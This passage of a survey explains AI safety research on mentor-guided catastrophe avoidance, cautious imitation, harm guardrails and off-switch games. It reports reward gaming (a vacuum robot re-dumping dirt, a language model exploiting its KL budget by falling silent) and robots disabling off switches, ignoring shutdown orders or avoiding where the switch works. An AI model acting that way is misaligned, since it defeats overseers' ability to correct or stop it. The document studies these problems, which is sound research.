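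With finitely many states, an agent can record the mentor's action the first time it reaches each state, and in a long enough run it will have asked about every state. But a rover with a camera never sees exactly the same image twice, so it has no record for its current state and must decide whether advice about another state still applies. A KWIK learner would check whether its remaining hypotheses agree. Plaut and colleagues' agent instead uses the distance between states, which requires an assumption about what that distance means.

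### Survival as a product

Plaut et al. (2024) consider only how to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The payoff μₜ(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all T steps gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The steps needn't be independent, because each payoff is already conditional on there having been no earlier catastrophe.

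If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, regret is the expected value of

log ∏ μₜ(sₜ, m(sₜ)) − log ∏ μₜ(sₜ, aₜ)

Both products use the states the agent actually visits. If the mentor would always survive and the agent survives with probability 0.99, the regret is about 0.01.

Sublinear regret is too weak a requirement here. Suppose an agent takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of death on 1,000 of its million steps. Its average loss is one millionth per step, but its chance of surviving is only 37 percent. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to go to zero as T, the planned length of the run, grows. An agent designed for a longer run takes smaller risks from the start, but its total regret doesn't shrink during the run.

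The agent never observes the payoffs. For example, a driver can see whether the car crashed, but not how likely a crash was. The agent learns only from the mentor's actions, so its behavior is the same whatever the payoffs are. A single run of the algorithm therefore satisfies the guarantee for every payoff function that meets the assumptions.

The mentor may be suboptimal, but its chance of surviving each step must stay above some positive minimum. Plaut and colleagues want a mentor that is almost always safe, and suggest that if an application has no such mentor, perhaps nobody should build it.

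### Advice that carries over

The central assumption is local generalization. For some constant L and any two states s and s′,

| μₜ(s, m(s)) − μₜ(s, m(s′)) | ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

The first term is the chance of surviving in s after taking the mentor's action for s, and the second is the chance of surviving in s after taking the action the mentor would take in s′. Advice for one state is therefore nearly as good in a similar state. In the paper's example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, a 3.1 mm spot with the same density and location is probably harmless too.

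Suppose a mentor would cross the rover's terrain everywhere except on one strip covering a ten-thousandth of it. An agent that asks at 1,000 random places has a 90 percent chance of missing the strip, but it will drive over it about 100 times in a million steps. If each of those crossings could be fatal, the agent would probably not survive. Let positions run from 0 to 1, with L = 1. Every point on the strip is within 0.00005 of a place where the mentor would cross, so crossing there lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.00005. The 100 crossings together carry a risk of at most half a percent.

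Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent cannot avoid catastrophe without local generalization, even when the mentor follows a simple policy and no opponent can choose the exact states. They also give other reasons for assuming local generalization. Psychologists and education researchers have studied how people transfer knowledge between similar situations, and this ability seems fundamental to intelligence. If the mentor is optimal, the assumption follows from Lipschitz continuity, a standard condition that limits how quickly payoffs change as the state changes.

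Risk can jump, for example if every spot over 3 mm is dangerous. Plaut and colleagues respond to this objection by noting that the state can be any numerical encoding of the situation, and that a good encoding would place spots on either side of that threshold far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding or the value of L, as long as it can get the distance to the nearest relevant state.

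This reply makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it also makes the distance harder to measure, because a designer may already have to know that 3 mm is the dangerous size to place the spots far apart. In the 2026 research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut also concedes that smoothness assumptions work poorly for close calls. A car that misses another by inches is in nearly the same situation as one that crashes, but only the crash is irreparable.

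### A mentor whose policy can be learned

Even with local generalization, an agent that rarely asks for help can fail if the mentor's policy is too complicated. The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the most danger in the middle of the section. Which action is safe varies independently between sections, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking in one.

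With a million steps, 1,000 queries and L = 1, the construction uses about 31,600 sections. The agent can ask for help in at most about 3 percent of them and has to guess in the others, so it is wrong almost half the time. Each wrong choice carries an average catastrophe risk of about eight in a million, but the agent has only about a 2 percent chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe, while the mentor would never have caused one.

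The positive results therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that isn't too complex. One version limits the class's VC dimension, the largest number of states on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of two actions. The class of rules "cross below a certain steepness, otherwise go around", with every possible cutoff, has VC dimension 1. This version also requires the states to be σ-smooth, meaning that no set of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution. An opponent then can't keep placing the rover right next to the cutoff.

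The other version allows such an opponent but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner. The steepness rule has an infinite Littlestone dimension because the opponent can always pick a slope between those already settled. Both versions assume realizability for the mentor's policy but not for the environment.

### The algorithm

The algorithm in the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues combines an ordinary learner, which predicts what the mentor would do, with a check on distance. For two actions, a concrete version works as follows:

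1. Give equal weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the class. In each state, draw a proposed action, with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that would take it.
2. Among the recorded states in which the mentor took this same action, find the one nearest to the current state.
3. If it is more than ε away, or if there is none, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action, and record the state and the action.
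4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
5. On each step, with a small probability k/T, also use the mentor's answer to update the weights, asking for it if necessary. Multiply the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong action by 0.37 and rescale.

Suppose the rover's state is the steepness of the slope, and ε is one degree. The mentor has crossed at 10 degrees and gone around at 16. If the learner proposes crossing a slope of 10.5 degrees, the rover crosses without asking. If the learner proposes going around that slope, the rover asks, because the nearest example of the mentor going around is 5.5 degrees away. At 13 degrees, the rover asks in either case.

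When the rover acts alone, it takes an action that the mentor chose in a state at most ε away. By local generalization, this lowers its chance of survival by at most Lε compared with the mentor's action for the current state. The distance check thus limits the harm from each mistake, and the learner makes few of them.

Bounding the number of queries is harder because the recorded states can be less than ε apart. For example, if the learner wrongly proposes going around at 10.2 degrees, the rover asks for help and records another crossing there. These extra queries happen only when the learner is wrong, so the limit on its mistakes also limits their number.

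### From predicting the mentor to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues prove their guarantee with three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder problem.

The first approach starts with a learner that sees the mentor's action after every step. The new learner asks the mentor on a random fraction k/T of the steps and ignores the others. If the original learner makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes on average at most (T/k) · R(k) mistakes in T steps. For a class with VC dimension d, R(k) is on the order of d log k + 1/σ.

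The second reduction adds the distance check. Since each mistake costs at most Lε, the regret in the survival problem is at most

L · ε · (T/k) · R(k)

In n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For T = 1,000,000 steps in one dimension, ε is 0.001 and T/k is about 32. Their product is about 0.032 and goes to zero as T grows.

The third reduction moves to an MDP that may contain traps, where the agent also has to earn reward. The algorithm stays the same. Regret now compares the rewards from separate runs by the mentor and the agent, and the proof splits it into two parts:

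- The loss from worse states is what the mentor earns in its own run, minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the states the agent visits.
- The loss from worse actions is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states, minus what the agent's actions earn there.

After the rover slides into a gully it cannot leave, all its further regret comes from being in a worse state, and none comes from choosing worse actions.

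Plaut and colleagues bound the loss from worse states by letting the survival probabilities stand for probabilities of moving between states. This works because the survival guarantee holds for every suitable payoff function at once. If the survival regret is at most r, the agent is at most r less likely than the mentor to be in any given set of states at any given step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from worse states is at most r per step, or rT in total. The loss from worse actions adds at most another r if rewards also satisfy local generalization, and a separate argument covers rewards that don't. Total regret is then at most (T + 1) · r, which is sublinear because r goes to zero as T grows.

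### The cost of many dimensions

Up to constants and logarithms, both regret and the number of queries are at most

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The last column of the table shows how long a run must be before this expression falls to 1 percent of the steps.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Value for a million steps | Steps needed to reach 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10¹² |
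| 5 | 11/12 | 316,000 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

An agent with ten-dimensional states may therefore ask for help on about half of its steps in a run of a million, so it would be barely self-sufficient. The regret bound also contains an omitted factor, d log T + 1/σ, which is about 15 for a million steps when d and σ are both 1. Including it raises the regret bound in one dimension from 32,000 to about 470,000.

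The cause is the number of queries needed to cover the space. With ε = 0.1, about ten queries cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length needs about ten billion. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko got the same exponent in their 2012 regret bound, which allowed infinitely many states but assumed every error was recoverable, so the exponent is not caused by traps. Kosoy's bound on delegations grows much more slowly, but it requires a finite list of hypotheses.

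Plaut and colleagues published the result in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026, and they say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Its list of policies can contain up to (41T)^d entries, or 1.7 quadrillion for a million steps and d = 2. The agent must observe the full state and know the class of mentor policies. It begins with no data and learns only from queries, so earlier demonstrations could replace many of them. It also ignores the rewards it receives, so unlike Kosoy's agent, it can't deliberately improve on its mentor.

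### Abstaining when there is no mentor

The algorithm also can't learn without a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with a safe option to do nothing. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar situations, and in each round it either follows this policy or abstains for a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1, but there is no limit on how much it can lose. Distance from a fixed familiar point measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

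Standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut show that a single blind trial can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Caution doesn't always help either. Suppose every input in a million rounds is a million units away and L = 1. Following the policy may always earn 1, or it may lose almost a million each time. A single trial could lose almost as much as the agent could ever earn, but an agent that never tries could miss all of that reward. As in Kosoy's pair of environments, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

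For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, their algorithm always abstains beyond a distance of ln T. It divides the region inside into small cubes and follows the policy in each one until the data show that the reward there is negative. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so with L = 1 a trial costs at most about 14, which is bad but not catastrophic. With fixed L and noise, regret is at most of the order of

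T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

An agent that always abstains never has regret above T, but the first term alone exceeds T until about 25 million rounds in one dimension, even with a constant of 1. The model also leaves out true traps, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. Liaw and Plaut suggest inescapable states as a better model of catastrophe.

### Can agents recognize unfamiliar inputs?

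Both algorithms assume that the agent measures distance perfectly. Many detectors exist for out-of-distribution inputs (inputs unlike the training data), but nobody knows whether the detectors measure a distance for which local generalization holds.

A test on the video game CoinRun gives reason to doubt that agents can reliably tell when to ask for help. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95 percent of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. Czempin and colleagues then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Plaut reports that two established methods for detecting unfamiliar states did no better than asking for help at random. One used an ensemble of networks, and the other learned a boundary around familiar data.

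Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those detectors usually face. This kind of change also matters for local generalization, since two nearly identical images require different actions.

Two simple rules did better, though only moderately. In the first, the agent asked for help when its most probable action had a low probability, much like Clouse's gap rule. In the second, the agent asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it went without finding the coin. The second rule works only because running to the wall is harmless. If the wall had been a trap, help would often have come too late.

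Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in a broader comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control, including detectors of unfamiliar inputs, in 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy.

The agents in this test never interacted with the expert during training, so Danesh and colleagues had to choose each method's settings without the expert. To do this, they trained a deliberately weak agent on a few of the tasks and rehearsed handovers from it to the fully trained agent. They attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the handover rules rather than to this rehearsal.

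Results with language models are more encouraging. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses random network distillation, which trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network predicts well on inputs like those it trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar input. Researchers first used this error to reward exploration, but it can also serve as a penalty that keeps a model close to familiar inputs. Earlier studies reached different conclusions about how well this works, and the paper finds that it can be effective in language modeling when properly implemented.

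An imperfect detector would weaken the theorem considerably. If an agent should ask for help in about 32,000 unfamiliar states but its detector misses 1 percent of them, it would act alone in about 320 states where local generalization puts no useful limit on how bad a mistake could be.

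## Cautious imitation and checks on harmful actions

An agent that copies a mentor doesn't have to work out which outcomes are good. The agent of Plaut and colleagues copies its mentor near states it has already asked about, which requires a reliable measure of distance between states. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) instead uses a posterior over possible mentor policies. Its imitator takes each action on its own with only the lowest probability that any plausible model of the mentor assigns to that action. Later work applies the same caution to a program that blocks another agent's action if it looks too harmful under at least one plausible theory of the world.

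### An imitator that underestimates every action

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. Rank the mentor-models by posterior weight. Keep every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and take the action with that probability.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, query the mentor, who then picks the action.
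4. After a query, update the weights by Bayes' rule.

The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more models. Suppose the rover has two equally likely models of its mentor.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Rover acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cross | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.6, so the rover queries with probability 0.4. Suppose model B is correct. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and cross one time in ten, although the mentor never crosses. The cautious rover never crosses as long as it keeps model B. With α = 0.01, it needs about eight queries on average to drop model A. After that, it copies the mentor exactly and stops querying.

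Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants every feature to appear with a certain probability. A client quits if some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better. The imitator started with 531,441 models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made 487 queries on average, or about 4 percent of the recommendations, and no client quit.

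### What the theorem says about rare events

Let w be the starting weight of the correct mentor-model. The imitator keeps this model forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 98 percent in the rover example. The cubes of the query probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

s = (|A| / α³) · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions. It follows that the expected number of queries in t steps grows no faster than t^(2/3).

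Now take any bad event that would happen within t steps with probability p if the mentor always acted. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the imitator still has the correct model, is at most

t²s / ( 27 · [ ln x − ln ln(1 + x) ]³ ), where x = (t²s / 27p)^(1/3)

This bound goes to zero as p does. As in the precedent theorem for the pessimistic agent, the designer doesn't have to define the event, but here the event can be arbitrarily complicated. The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is on the list and that the world responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it.

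However, the bound shrinks extremely slowly. In the rover example, s is 180 million. For a run of 1,000 steps, the bound falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−24,500), so it is useful only for events that the mentor would practically never cause. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on α³ can be improved. As with the pessimistic agent, letting the mentor act alone at first usually raises w.

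### Why a penalty for distance fails

A pure imitator can't do much better than its mentor. Developers of language models therefore use a compromise. They first train a model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning to increase a reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy π from the base policy β:

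KL(π ‖ β) = Σₐ π(a) · ln( π(a) / β(a) )

If the base policy gives an action a probability of 1 in 22,000, making that action certain produces a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base policy. If the base policy gives the action zero probability, any chance of taking it makes the divergence infinite.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each base probability by the exponential of the reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose an imitator gives crossing a probability of 0.001, only because it can't rule crossing out, and crossing earns 10 units more than anything else. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the new policy crosses 96 percent of the time. If the base policy were the mentor's own, which never crosses, the new policy would never cross either.

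In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Bengio, Hutter and Russell prove that this problem is hard to avoid with a Bayesian imitator that considers all computable policies:

1. Take any simple event that has never happened. For every mentor-model, the list also contains a twin that behaves identically until the event and then follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward.
2. A program for the twin needs only a few extra instructions. If they take 30 bits, the twin has at least 2^(−30) of the original model's weight.
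3. As in the precedent theorem, data can't change this ratio until the event happens.
4. After the event, an agent can follow the high-reward policy at a total cost of at most 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continues.

The pessimistic agent uses similar twins to avoid unprecedented events, but here they let the agent misbehave with little penalty. The penalty is low because the imitator treats the agent's actions as if the mentor had taken them, so it expects more strange actions once the agent has taken a few.

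More training data helps very little. The agent can wait for the simplest event that hasn't happened yet, and that event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The researchers compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The teacher that stopped talking

The four researchers looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher and received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. Each 256-token conversation had a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

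With a total budget of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. The first few silences used most of the budget, and after that silence was likely under the base model. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't weaken the effect, so the researchers advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than the average per token.

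In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model over the agent with a budget of 20 nats 89 percent of the time, and over the agent with a budget of 10 nats 85 percent of the time. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agent strayed further from human behavior than its budget suggests.

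The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a small budget can allow a lasting change in behavior, but not that high-reward policies tend to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is a harmless failure.

One proposal is to use the cautious imitator as the base policy. As long as the imitator keeps the correct model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does, so the penalty is at least as large as it would be with the mentor's policy. In the rover example, the lowest probability for crossing is zero, so no finite budget allows it. If every action would exceed the budget, the agent asks for help.

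Nobody has a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model. Several separately trained models could replace the list of mentor-models, but the researchers hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover every relevant possibility. The method may also prevent an agent from using good strategies that no person would think of.

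### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a limit C. The guardrail does not otherwise restrict how the agent plans for reward.

The obvious estimate is the average over the posterior. They compare this to a vote in a committee where one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member is in the minority, the vote can go badly wrong. Their guardrail instead uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory, and it decides which theories are plausible by the same α rule as the cautious imitator. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

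P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | theory), taken over the plausible theories

Suppose the rover has three theories with weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their respective estimates of the chance that crossing ends in disaster are 0.1, 2 and 50 percent. The weighted average is 0.77 percent, so a guardrail that used the average with a limit of 1 percent would allow the crossing. If each theory started with a weight of at least 0.01, α = 0.0004 is small enough for 95 percent confidence. With this α, the guardrail keeps all three theories, uses the highest estimate of 50 percent and blocks the crossing.

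A simpler rule works in the long run if the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the most weight, another theory can be picked only if it predicts more harm. But the theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, and an agent's data are rarely independent.

### The exploding slot machine

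Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a slot machine with ten arms, designed to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. The agent can see each arm's ten yes-or-no features, but not the list of which features count toward the reward. An arm's reward is the number of its features on that list, plus random noise. An episode lasts 25 pulls, but the machine explodes and ends it early if a reward exceeds a limit set at about the best arm's average reward.

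The experiment consisted of 10,000 episodes. A guardrail that knew the true theory nearly eliminated explosions when C was small. At C = 0.1, explosions were common even with this guardrail, because 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each carry a combined risk of 93 percent. A guardrail that averaged over the posterior prevented explosions at small C but allowed many at larger C.

The results for the most cautious plausible theory depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and the machine often exploded. In between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than plain averaging.

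The hidden list has 1,024 equally likely values, so the theorem gives 95 percent confidence only if α is below 0.00005. The guardrail blocks nearly everything when α is that small. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50 percent chance of exploding.

### Scientist AI in 2026

In June 2025, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to build an AI system that could act as such a guardrail (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). The system, Scientist AI, is meant to predict the world without goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design.

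A neural network learns to approximate a posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the network learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than saying nothing, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. An increase in the probability of harm from 0.01 to 0.02 percent therefore counts the same as one from 10 to 18 percent. Unlike the guardrail in the 2024 theorem, this one uses an estimate of the averaged posterior, with a safety margin for errors.

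The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that hides harm. This probability is at most C · R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Nobody can yet compute C or R directly, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because a hidden plan needs many coordinated errors, which training doesn't reward. They give the example of a plan that needs 10,000 wrong safety judgments. If 1 percent of predictors made each error, independently of the others, only a fraction of 10^(−20,000) would make them all. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and one shared misunderstanding could cause many of these errors at once.

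The design is still incomplete. The 2026 paper lists requirements for sorting claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes the experiments that would test its assumptions. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Scientist AI was still under construction in November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

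### Three objections to the guardrail

One objection is that computing an exact posterior over theories of the world is intractable. Finding the most cautious plausible theory is even harder because it requires a new search for every action. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to do both quickly. Such networks make mistakes, and an agent that searches for high rewards may find the actions whose harm the network underestimates, much as the silent teacher found a weakness in its base model. The reply in the 2026 paper is that a poor approximation doesn't give the predictor an incentive to deceive. That is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't cover unintentional errors, which can also let a disastrous action through.

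Even with a perfect posterior, the guardrail can veto too many actions, because some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. The 2024 paper suggests that a mentor could demonstrate that certain actions are safe. Longer runs make the problem worse because the risk limit for each action must be stricter. To keep the total risk over 25 actions below 5 percent, the guardrail would have to limit each one to about 0.2 percent. The 2026 design also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is false if the answer is a warning.

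The hardest objection may be that someone has to define harm. The designer could describe it in ordinary language and let the posterior cover several interpretations, so that any interpretation under which an action is harmful counts towards blocking it. But if the system learns from records of harm, "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the records are wrong. A guardrail with a small enough α keeps both theories, and can block a first attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They reply that theirs can be imperfect because it is used only in the guardrail and never as a training goal. The guardrail still can't block a kind of harm that none of its interpretations includes.

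## Deferring to a person because the goal is uncertain

A guardrail depends on a definition of harm, and most reinforcement learning agents depend on a reward that a designer wrote. The definition or the reward can leave out something people care about. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

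The agent could instead treat the goal as unknown. It may then defer even when it knows exactly what its actions will do, because a person knows better whether the result is worth having.

If an agent in an ordinary MDP is unsure of its reward function and can't learn more about it, it does best by maximizing the average of the possible reward functions, just as it would if that average were its known reward. The uncertainty starts to matter when a person's behavior gives the agent information about the goal.

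### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that represents what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over it. Alan Fern and colleagues studied a similar problem in 2014. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

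Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but they teach the robot to make a set worth 4.1 more.

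Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behavior, leaves out this kind of teaching because it assumes the person acts as if the robot weren't there.

The game is easier to solve than most games with private information, because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. The robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces the computation needed by an exponential factor and relaxes the assumption that the person is rational.

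### What an off switch is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same four researchers ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. Only the person knows U. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Without the person, the robot's best choice is worth max(E[U], 0). A perfectly informed person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is therefore

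E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This can't be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is greater than zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1. A perfectly informed person would prevent the bad outcome, so deferring has an expected value of 7. The robot therefore gains 6 on average by leaving the switch alone, even though the action is probably good.

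If the person misjudges the action with probability p, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p. Deferring is then worth

0.7 · 10 · (1 − p) − 0.3 · 20 · p = 7 − 13p

This is more than 1 only if p is below 6/13, or about 46 percent.

People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one of the paper's models, the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 10, the person allows the good action 73 percent of the time and the bad one 12 percent of the time, so deferring is worth about 4.4.

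The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the person errs 5 percent of the time and the robot is 98 percent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.4 and deferring 9.29, so the robot acts. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) derives the same result for a person who judges each option with random error. For a robot that is certain, waiting yields a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, which is less than the better of the two unless they are equal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes that a robot stays under the supervision of a fallible person only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants.

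An agent should sometimes ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants, because it would defer more but be less useful, especially if it had many actions to choose from.

### When the robot has learned enough

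The best-known objection comes from *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital. The article points out that a robot can learn from people without letting them switch it off. Suppose the robot in the example can disable its switch, watch the person until it knows U, and then act only if U is 10. This plan is worth 7, as much as deferring to a perfect judge and more than deferring to anyone who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal.

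A robot has a reason to defer only if it believes that people's behavior reflects the true goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If its designers made the goal impossible to learn, an option discussed on Arbital, the robot would maximize the average of the possible goals instead of deferring.

One reply is that a robot that has learned the right goal no longer needs correcting. Arbital accepts this for a prior that reliably leads to the right goal, but says that nobody knows how to write one. The disagreement is largely about realizability, meaning whether the prior includes the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only which color that is. It has a reason to ask about the color, but no answer would make it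 doubt that it should make paperclips. Designers who want an off switch in case the prior is bad therefore can't get one from uncertainty within that prior.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that most agents in practice have settled goals, so uncertainty would rarely lead them to defer. It also describes an opposing view from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that an agent trained to accept correction may tend to keep accepting it. No result has resolved the question yet.

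### A wrong list of goals

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that uses a person's orders to infer what the person wants. If its model is correct, the robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. Some disobedience is therefore useful. For instance, a self-driving car shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

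A robot with a wrong model can disobey when it shouldn't. Suppose a person orders a medium speed, but every goal on the robot's list favors either the highest speed or the lowest. No goal on the list makes the order optimal, so the robot won't follow it, however often the person repeats it.

In simulations, robots whose models left out features the person cared about were too disobedient and sometimes earned less than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also had the robot test its model by obeying the first ten orders regardless. After each order, it checks whether the goal it would infer from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the answer is often no, the robot keeps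 obeying. With this test, the robot earned more when features were missing and did as well as before when none were missing.

A test like this catches only some errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a mistake in the reward function. A safe option is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot values the risky option at 54 when it is worth −50. The robot takes the risky option and ignores an order to shut down. Learning more about the person doesn't help, because the robot calculates the wrong reward even when it knows the correct θ. This happens in 5 percent of cases, and the loss averages 2.5 over all cases, which is more than the person can hope to gain from the others.

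If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the places where the switch works if it can. Carey argues for guarantees that depend on one small, verified part of the program instead of a perfect model of what people want. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate over whether the behavior is a feature, as Milli and colleagues suggest, or a bug, as Carey suggests.

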